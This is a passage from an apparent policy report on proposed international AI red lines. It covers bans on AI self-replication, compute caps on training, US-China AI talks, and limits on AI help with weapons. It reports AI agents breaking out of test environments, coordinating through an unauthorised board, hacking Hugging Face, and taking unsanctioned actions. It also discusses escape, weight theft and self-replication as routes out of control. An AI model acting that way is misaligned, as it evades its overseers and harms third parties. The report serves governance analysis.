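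OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported more reassuring results from tests of Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini between April 2024 and February 2025. When tested on separate tasks related to replication, the models could complete only a few of the key ones. The Fudan researchers believe their result contradicts this, because the models they used ranked below o1 and Gemini 1.0 on many public scoreboards. Both findings could be correct, because the tasks and the agent programs differed. The developers had not published enough detail about their agent programs for outsiders to repeat the tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the tools around them.

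Even supporters of a red line accept that such experiments fall short of replication in the wild. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and helped organise the Global Call, wrote in an online discussion that current systems were not yet capable enough to replicate at full scale on the internet. He regarded self-improvement as the nearer danger.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to replicate itself. AISI defines self-replication as models creating copies of themselves that can spread across the internet, and the tests cover skills such as obtaining computing power independently. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of these skills were improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments. The success rate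 on the replication tests rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

A system that succeeds on 60 percent of component tasks may have a much lower or higher chance of replicating. If replication took four independent steps and the system had a 60 percent chance of completing each, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. If it could try each step three times, the chance would rise to 77 percent. How much retries help depends on whether a failure alerts anyone, which a simplified test does not measure.

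The models were also weaker at some skills than others. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Its results end in the third quarter of 2025, so they describe models more than a year older than those in use in November 2026. AISI also found that, over the same two years, success on software tasks that take a person about an hour rose from under 5 percent to over 40 percent. Newer systems may well have overcome some of the weaknesses.

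Events in 2026 weakened the reassurance about spontaneous behaviour. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI counted nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Neither paper describes an agent replicating, which would mean copying its own weights to another computer and running them there. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face showed, without permission, some of the skill AISI found weakest in 2025.

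### Three draft rules

The main ways of writing a prohibition produce different rules against replication. The first draft below follows Article 1 of the laser protocol, the second uses the idea behind the scientists' and campaigners' wordings, and the third adapts the duty of precaution in Article 2. In all three, authorisation means permission from both whoever is responsible for the system and the owner of the receiving computer.

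- Purpose test: no one may use or transfer an AI system specifically designed, as its sole function or as one of its functions, to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running without authorisation.
- Capability test: no one may develop, use or transfer an AI system that is able to copy itself to another computer and keep the copy running without authorisation.
- Conduct rule: no one may cause or knowingly allow an AI system to copy itself to another computer without authorisation. Anyone who develops or operates AI systems must take all feasible precautions to prevent this, including staff training and other practical measures.

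The laser protocol binds states and, through them, their armed forces. A treaty containing any of these rules would also have to require governments to pass laws covering companies and private individuals. The table shows how each rule would apply to four cases.

| Case | Purpose test | Capability test | Conduct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service starting extra copies of a model | Allowed | Depends on what counts as the system | Allowed, with precautions |
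| Malware built around a small open model | Banned | Banned, and perhaps the open model too | Banned |
| Coding agent never trained to replicate | Allowed | Banned if it is able to | Allowed, with precautions |
| Agent that copies itself during a test | Allowed, unless somebody built it to | Banned | Allowed if authorised; otherwise depends on the precautions |

A company that offers a model over the internet runs many copies at once, and its software starts more on other servers when demand rises and shuts them down when it falls. No person approves each copy, but the company has approved the arrangement and owns or rents the servers, so neither the purpose test nor the conduct rule would prohibit it. The capability test could prohibit it. The model does not copy itself, because separate software does that, but if a court treated the model and that software as one system, the system would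 be able to make copies and every large AI service would be illegal. The scientists' demand for "explicit" approval is also unclear here, since a general setting that an engineer chose months earlier may or may not count.

If an agent starts further agents to share its work and they all use the same model on the developer's servers, they are extra sessions, and the agent has not copied any weights. A drafter could exclude this case by defining replication as copying the weights, though that would also exclude an agent that spread its program widely while relying on a remote model. The developer could at least cut off such an agent's access to the model.

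Suppose a criminal writes a program that carries a small open model, uses it to decide what to do on each computer it enters, and copies itself onward. All three rules forbid this. The purpose test works better here than it did for lasers, because investigators can read the instructions to spread in the program itself. Existing laws against unauthorised access to computers would usually apply too. American prosecutors used one against Robert Morris, the student whose worm spread across the early internet in 1988. A treaty would mainly add a duty on states to prosecute such criminals and not to release such programs themselves.

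The rules give different results for the company that published the small model. The purpose test does not cover the model, because the company designed it for general use. The capability test might, because the Fudan results suggest that a model with 14 billion weights can sometimes replicate with an ordinary agent program. But a ban would be of little use once the model was published, since people who had already downloaded it would keep it. Under the conduct rule, the company would have to take feasible precautions before publishing. It could test the model and withhold it if the results were bad, but it could not monitor or switch off copies after publication. States that value open models would probably insist that publication remains lawful, and they could cite the word "feasible" in support.

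A coding agent is the equivalent of the tank rangefinder. Its developer wanted a tool that writes programs, installs software and repairs servers, and never trained it to replicate. The agent would pass the purpose test even if it replicates well, but fail the capability test. To comply with the capability test, the developer would have to remove skills its customers want or prove that the agent cannot combine them to replicate. Proving this would be difficult, as the disagreement between the Fudan group and the big developers showed.

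The conduct rule permits the agent, and compliance depends on what its developer did to stop it from copying itself. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. As precautions, participants suggested denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them, keeping them away from large financial and cloud computing services, and requiring computing providers to keep logs. But they recognised that a capable model might get around these measures by finding a fault in its hosting environment or persuading a person to do what it could not. The restrictions would also prevent some useful work, because an agent that manages cloud servers needs access to them.

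The Fudan researchers asked AI systems to replicate on the researchers' own server, with permission from everyone whose permission was needed. The purpose test would allow this experiment because the agent program was general-purpose. It would forbid researchers from training a system specifically to replicate, even for study, unless the treaty made an exception like the one for training and countermeasures in the December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons.

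A ban based on capability would discourage testing more than one based on conduct. A system would become illegal as soon as a test showed it could replicate, so a developer that tested carefully would risk penalties, while one that never tested could claim ignorance. Drafters could reduce the problem by making tests compulsory, but Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied (which exclude the United States and China), only the European Union imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. A rule based on conduct would not punish a developer for what a test reveals. If the agent copied itself without being asked but stayed inside the test environment, the precautions worked. If it escaped, investigators would ask whether the precautions had been reasonable, and a state could require the developer to report the escape even if they were.

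The conduct rule deals best with these four cases, but it has a serious defect: a penalty can deter people, but it may not help once a copy has escaped, because the copy may be impossible to recall. Across the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and they warn that enforcement therefore comes only after harm. The duty of precaution partly solves this problem because a government can enforce it before a system escapes. In the laser protocol, however, the duty applies to soldiers who know the hazards of the device they are using. An AI developer may not know what its model can do, and a duty to take "feasible" precautions would mean little without a minimum list of tests and safeguards.

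Drafters could require stricter precautions for more capable systems. A system that replicated in a demanding test would remain legal, but its developer would have to protect the weights more closely, restrict the system's access to other computers and accept outside inspection. Coding agents with this ability could then stay on the market, and regulators could act before a system escaped. Someone would still have to decide what counts as replicating in a demanding test.

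### The dispute over clarity

When the organisers of the Global Call discussed it online, the main complaint was about whether anyone could draw that line. One critic argued that a red line needs an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic government action, and that almost none of the campaign's examples had one. On replication, the critic said, models kept improving at the relevant tests, with no natural point at which to stop them. Other examples described things that AI systems were arguably doing already. To show that the format would fit almost any regulation, the critic made up a few bad red lines, such as a ban on systems that threaten many people's jobs. The critic also expected conflict later, because signatories of the same text might find they had agreed to quite different policies.

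The campaigners replied that the call was a first step and that choosing the lines would come next. They conceded that lines about what systems can do have a grey area, but thought governments could set a threshold even where no natural one exists. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants, for example, choose an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and could have chosen one ten times higher or lower. A treaty could state the prohibition in general terms and leave a technical body to define and update the tests. In a separate reply about enforcement and verification, Segerie wrote that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect the companies would help a great deal.

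The critic is right about the capability wording. A success rate that climbs from 5 to 60 percent in two years has no obvious point at which to draw a line, and the rate changes with the test. The campaigners' comparison with aircraft is weaker than it seems, because aviation regulators can check their number against decades of accidents and millions of flights, and nobody has comparable records for escaped AI systems. But the campaigners are right that an arbitrary number can still be useful. The negotiators in Vienna accepted the 20/200 figure for blindness even though it suited laser injuries badly.

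The complaint is much weaker against a rule about conduct, because a copy of a system either is or isn't running on somebody's computer without permission. Russell and his co-authors proposed that a good red line should be well defined and measurable, obviously unacceptable, and the same everywhere. They admitted that defamation, discrimination and advice on weapons of mass destruction were hard to define, but did not list replication among the difficult examples, perhaps because their wording forbids the act of copying. The rule would still need to specify that the copying is done without permission, or it would outlaw a technician's agent that backs itself up on request.

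### Whether a ban could still be preventive

It is too late to ban the bare ability of an AI system to start a copy of itself. The eleven systems that succeeded at Fudan used models that people could download by early 2025, and no treaty can recall them. A ban could still precede a harder version of the ability, in which a system steals its own weights from a protected server, finds computers for itself and survives attempts to remove it. AISI treats the skills it tests as prerequisites for escaping human control and does not claim that any model has combined them all. But time may be short. In a 2024 Google DeepMind forecast exercise cited by the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, experts thought AI systems might replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

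A ban on the act of autonomous replication has a better chance of being preventive than a ban on the ability, because the ability is already common and the act is not. Lasers were similarly common in 1995, when blinding laser weapons were not. Companies could agree not to let their systems copy themselves without permission and give up nothing they sell, though they would have to pay for the precautions. Criminals would ignore the rule. Some intelligence agencies might want malware that adapts as it spreads, and a government that released it could deny responsibility, because a running copy does not show who started it.

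A treaty can prevent deliberate releases more easily than accidental ones, because no one decides to cause an accident. The laser precedent is less helpful for accidents because every blinding laser needed a soldier to fire it, and a state that trained its soldiers had done most of what the protocol required. An AI agent that escapes may have ignored its instructions, so training the developer's staff would matter less than securing the model's weights and detecting the escape quickly.

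### What became of the 2026 deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In one path its organisers described, governments would endorse a first set of lines at the AI summit in India in February, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define clear and verifiable ones in Geneva in July. By December the General Assembly would invite negotiations, or a group of willing ministers would open them. The organisers have since reported contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, where participants repeatedly named loss of control as an unacceptable risk. Their progress report, updated in mid-2026, lists no red line that governments have agreed on since the launch.

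The subject did become prominent at the UN. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI, including loss of human control.

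The two leading AI powers were also far apart at the meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The day before, President Trump had told the Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted common testing standards, incident reporting and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

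The United States objects to international control of AI in general, so a better definition of replication would not remove its objection. In that respect its position is closer to the one it took on autonomous weapons than to the one on lasers, where it had named the exemptions it needed. The United States and China did reach a narrow agreement on AI incidents that month. Both governments would want prompt notice if an escaped system were copying itself across borders, so they might accept a duty to report such an incident more readily than a prohibition.

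On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists its aims as a shared understanding of risks, comparable assessments, common terms and lessons from serious incidents. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The end of that period would be almost a year after the campaign's deadline. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was asking for less than a ban, but a ban based on any measure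 of capability would need those common methods first.

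## Self-improving AI and limits on computing power

The red line that scientists drew up in Beijing in 2024 covers AI systems that improve or copy themselves, and so does one of the examples published with the Global Call. If an AI system could do the work of the people who build AI, each generation might help build the next one faster. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that such a loop could produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. The paper, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, contains a draft treaty. The treaty makes little attempt to define self-improvement, and its main rule limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model.

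### Where self-improvement begins

Self-improvement is harder to recognise than copying because an AI system can contribute to it in many small ways. Suppose engineers at an AI company use its current model to build the next one. At first the model writes small programs for them. Later it finds faults in the training code, runs experiments and writes practice problems for the new model to learn from. Eventually it also chooses the experiments, and the engineers read a summary. An inspector could not identify the day on which self-improvement began. The model also never alters its own weights, because the work produces a different model.

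The Beijing wording requires human approval and assistance. The engineers in this example approve the budget and supply the computers, so the company would comply even if the model did almost everything else. A rule requiring people to approve every change would outlaw ordinary practices such as automated searches for the best training settings.

The AI's share of the work depends on whether a developer counts code, working hours or decisions. Scher and colleagues mention claims by large technology companies that AI writes a substantial part of their code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the figure at up to 30 percent in April 2025. But a model could write most of the code for experiments that people designed, or write very little code and still supply the most important idea. If a treaty capped the share of research done by AI, companies would have a reason to choose the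 measure that gave the lowest share.

A system can also improve without training, for example by writing better instructions for itself or building itself a new tool. The draft treaty defines training as a process that changes a model's weights and similar internal numbers, so it would not count these improvements as training.

### The draft treaty's thresholds

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could use this as a legal test, because only the catastrophe itself would prove conclusively that a system met the definition. They would have preferred to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand. Instead, they set a threshold on the computation used in training as a proxy, because inspectors can measure it. The unit is the floating-point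 operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

| Computation used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 | Banned |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed if reported in advance and approved, using only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 | Free |

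The draft would also require parties to assume that anyone who exceeds these limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. The developer's actual intentions would make no difference, whereas under the laser protocol a maker can dispute what its product was designed for. A developer could not lower its count by calculating with less precise numbers, because the draft counts either the total operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

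The proposed ban would apply to training runs slightly smaller than those behind the most capable models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24, and more must have done so since. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a successor on that scale. The limit for further training is lower because many of these models are already public. Governments cannot take them back, but they might be able to stop anyone from improving them much.

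The 10^22 threshold for monitoring is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its standard of comparison, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors can visit.

Scher and colleagues call all these numbers guesses. They chose low ones because nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and they consider too high a limit much worse than too low a one. They also point to older treaties with numerical caps. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and a 1922 naval treaty set limits that forced the main powers to scrap dozens of large warships. These precedents show that governments can accept a numerical limit, even one below what they already have. But unlike a limit on explosive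 power, a limit of 10^24 operations allows better models every year.

### Protocol IV as a model

The opening article of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues commits every party not to develop superintelligence. They cite the laser protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous new technology and quote its first article. They add that this wording is not meant to stop anyone from testing a blinding laser weapon or making one by accident. Their treaty has to prevent the accidental creation of superintelligence, so it also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it.

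The difference is larger than Scher and colleagues suggest, because the laser protocol leaves deliberate development legal too. It is a precedent for agreeing on a ban before a weapon spreads, but not for stopping research. Allowing development did little harm with lasers, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, creating it once would be enough to cause the harm they fear. Their wider rule is also much vaguer than the protocol's "specifically designed", so it needs thresholds and a list of restricted research to define it.

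The list covers better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many sites to avoid detection, and better AI chips. It deals with self-improvement indirectly, since the ban would apply whether a company assigned this research to its staff or to a model. The authors would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, which they think is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. These checks would work less well if AI systems did most of the research, because a handful of people could then run a large secret project.

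The paper recognises part of this problem. It says that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. In August 2025 it judged that existing models were not obviously capable of such automation. That judgement becomes less reliable the longer governments wait.

### How a fixed cap loosens

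Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, training is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as efficient. An unchanged cap of 10^24 operations would then permit a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. The table shows the same calculation for other periods, and its last column gives the cap that would hold the permitted level of ability constant.

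| Years | 10^24 operations achieve what once took | 10^22 operations achieve what once took | Cap needed to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

After one year, the cap would allow a new model as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which it was set to exclude. After a little over four years, developers could reach the originally forbidden level of capability in training runs too small to need approval.

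Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If an invention of that size came on top of three years of ordinary progress, training would be about 194 times as efficient, and a model that once took 1.9 × 10^26 operations to train would fit under the unchanged cap. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps because they might come with little warning.

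The ban on research is supposed to slow this drift. If it cut the yearly gain from threefold to one and a half times, the cap would permit the equivalent of only 3.4 × 10^24 operations after three years. The ban's success would therefore matter more than the exact cap. If the ban failed, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors need to watch would shrink by two-thirds each year, and a limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

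### Who may change the numbers

The voting rule matters more for a compute cap than for the laser protocol, because a cap weakens over time if nobody revises it. Under the draft, the head of a technical body may change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could therefore weaken the treaty by refusing to approve a lower threshold.

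*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version published online alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up a council of fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority decides. This would keep the thresholds up to date more reliably, but the two leading AI powers could be outvoted on limits to their own industries. They would probably find the version with the veto easier to join, just as the main military powers are more comfortable with consensus in the CCW.

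### Costs, cheating and political will

The most obvious objection is the harm to lawful uses. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful abilities and the American lead in AI, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They reply that existing models could stay in service and that research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The technical body could also exempt activities such as developing self-driving cars, even above the cap. These exemptions would protect specialised products fairly well, but they would do much less for companies whose main product is a general model that they regularly replace with a better one. Unlike the laser ban, this treaty would stop a large industry from doing its central work.

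The approval procedure would also burden developers. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve every run above 10^22 operations in writing, and either could refuse. A French company would need permission from both governments to train a medium-sized model. It would also have to let the technical body's staff see its training code and data, though the draft forbids inspectors to carry data away and requires a log of who looks at it. The online version is less strict. An international agency approves the runs, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days.

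Cheating would mostly involve hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds machines that the factories need. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory.

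Small hidden groups of chips would matter more as training became more efficient. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 5 × 10^23 operations. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years the same run would be equivalent to more than 10^25 operations at the original efficiency. The run would be illegal without approval, but inspectors might never learn of it because the chips would be in an unmonitored building. To make the treaty acceptable, the draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites such as military data centres, but a government that wanted to cheat would presumably use those sites first.

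Critics might also fear that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, one to ten people could control a superintelligence. That reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away or never comes, the surveillance would have served no purpose.

The last objection is that the leading powers do not want such a treaty. The authors agree that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to want one, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures. They expect leaders who understood the danger to act, since even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify action. Much therefore depends on whether leaders believe the risk is that high. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, most respondents from the main AI conferences put the chance of an extremely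 bad outcome below 10 percent if AI came to outperform people at everything, while 38 percent put it at 10 percent or higher. Past weapons bans suggest a further difficulty, because states have mostly given up weapons they could do without, and both governments consider advanced AI essential.

### How such an agreement would end

Governments may be more willing to accept a limit if they know how it can be lifted. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how this could work for a cap on training computation like the one in the draft. He looked at earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specified how the parties would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly dealt with states that want to leave early.

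Finke grades several possible conditions for raising the cap. He gives the most weight to whether a condition reflects the real danger, then to how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used something like it. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it has little to do with whether AI has become safe. A condition based on progress in safety research reflects the danger better but is harder to judge. In a security test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had agreed to raise the cap once a system passed the first test, they would have raised it too early.

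He therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events occurred. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to leave before that country overtook them.

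This five-year cap is easier to sign than the institute's draft, which is meant to last until the danger has passed, possibly for decades. But a government that dislikes the cap could wait five years, reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short to make superintelligence safe. Finke assumes that AI would keep improving under a cap. With threefold yearly gains, a cap that nobody lowered would be 243 times looser after five years.

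A right to leave can also cause disputes. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause on extraordinary events. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many parties still do not recognise its departure. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if every country able to build advanced AI had joined. He also thinks that a ban on a dangerous capability itself, such as autonomous replication, might not need conditions for relaxing it. But he finds that determined developers could get around every existing definition of such capabilities.

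### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The proposals in both papers need the agreement of the United States and China. The two governments began a dialogue on AI in 2026, but it has not dealt with limits on training. Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in Beijing in May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When they met in Washington in September, they added a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Greek site InfoCom notes that the White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

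VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes specialists on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the two governments would be likely to use it if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Such a channel avoids having to define self-improvement, because it applies to harm that has already happened.

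On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary and his side's lead negotiator, outlined a somewhat wider agenda. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would help with any later rule based on capability, though neither side has promised to act on the results.

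Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The agreement restricts conduct, so it needs no definition of what an AI system can do, but nobody has explained what makes a military action major. A ship's gun that automatically fires at a missile would presumably not count as a major action. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

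In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. A compute treaty would require the two governments to track chips together, but the United States now uses its control over chips to stay ahead of China. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump wants "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The institute's draft would almost certainly not meet that condition.

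Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on at present. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that the two sides confirmed another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

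## Help with mass-casualty weapons, and AI in nuclear launch decisions

Two other proposed red lines would require much less of governments than a cap on training. One would stop AI systems from helping people make biological or chemical weapons, which nearly every country has already renounced. The other would keep humans in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and no government has said it wants to hand that decision to AI. They raise different drafting problems because an AI system can help with a weapon to varying degrees, while a launch decision is a single act that only nine governments could carry out.

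### How the conventions define what they ban

The 1972 convention on biological weapons bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", without listing specific germs. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not for an attack. The 1993 convention on chemical weapons similarly treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. The convention's lists identify chemicals for inspectors to monitor. Chlorine is not listed because waterworks use it in bulk, but a shell filled with it is still a chemical weapon.

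This is a purpose test, but it differs from the one in Protocol IV, under which a laser's status depends on what its designers meant it to do. The status of a drum of chlorine depends on what its present owner intends to do with it, and that can change. The conventions' test also covers substances that nobody had thought of when states wrote it. Nerve agents of the Novichok type were already illegal as weapons before states agreed in 2019 to add them to the lists.

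An AI model fits this test badly because it is neither a germ nor a chemical. Both conventions also ban equipment designed for using the weapons, but a general-purpose model is not designed for that. If a government trained a model to develop germs for its weapons programme, the programme would already break the convention, and the model would mainly be evidence of the breach. A company that sells a general-purpose model can truthfully name a peaceful purpose, as the maker of a coding agent can.

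The rules on assistance reach further. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not help anyone "in any way" to do what it forbids, and they must pass laws applying the same prohibitions to people and companies. Those laws would clearly cover someone who used a model to plan a poison gas attack. They probably would not cover the company behind the model, because assisting a crime normally requires some knowledge of it, and a developer seldom knows who is asking a question or why. The case would be stronger against a company that learned what a customer was doing and kept serving him.

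At the London meeting organised by The Future Society, several experts nevertheless wanted to base the red line on these conventions. They feared that a new treaty might be weaker, and suggested using court rulings to extend the old prohibitions to AI. This would avoid a new negotiation, which is unlikely to succeed given the rivalry between the United States and China. But a court would still have to decide how much help is too much, and a purpose test gives it no way to measure help. The biological convention also has no inspectors to supply evidence.

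### How much help is too much

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed a capability test instead. In the wording of IDAIS, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". They also said no system should breach the two conventions, which is loosely worded, since only states can violate a treaty. The rule on design does not specify which actors count or what their ability should be compared with. The word "design" is also narrow, since someone who wants to spread a known disease needs help obtaining and growing the germ.

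AI developers had to be more specific because they use such thresholds to decide how to release their models. They report how each model measures against the thresholds in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps novices create known biological or chemical threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. A model reached Anthropic's threshold that year if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Both companies also had a higher level, which included helping experts or state programmes with new kinds of weapon.

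| Wording | Whose ability | Help with what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, 2024 | Any "actors" | Designing weapons | Prohibition |
| OpenAI, 2025, "High" level | Novices | Creating known threats | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2025, first level | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining weapons and using them | Stronger safeguards |
| The Future Society's participants, 2025 | Malicious actors | Developing weapons, with any useful information | Prohibition |

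A developer whose model crosses one of these company thresholds may still release it, but has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company was certain that its model had crossed the threshold. If they were wrong, the result was some unnecessary filtering that annoyed some biologists. Under a prohibition, the same mistake would take a product off the market, so companies would contest doubtful results.

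The last wording in the table does not distinguish between degrees of help. Participants in London proposed that AI systems should never produce information that can assist malicious actors in developing these weapons. Taken literally, this forbids a good deal of ordinary biology teaching, because students can ask the same questions as terrorists.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as people who had only the internet. The company had judged beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would be acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. It added the safeguards even though the result was in the acceptable range. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and the scores measured written plans, not the ability to make a weapon.

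### A trial with novices in a laboratory

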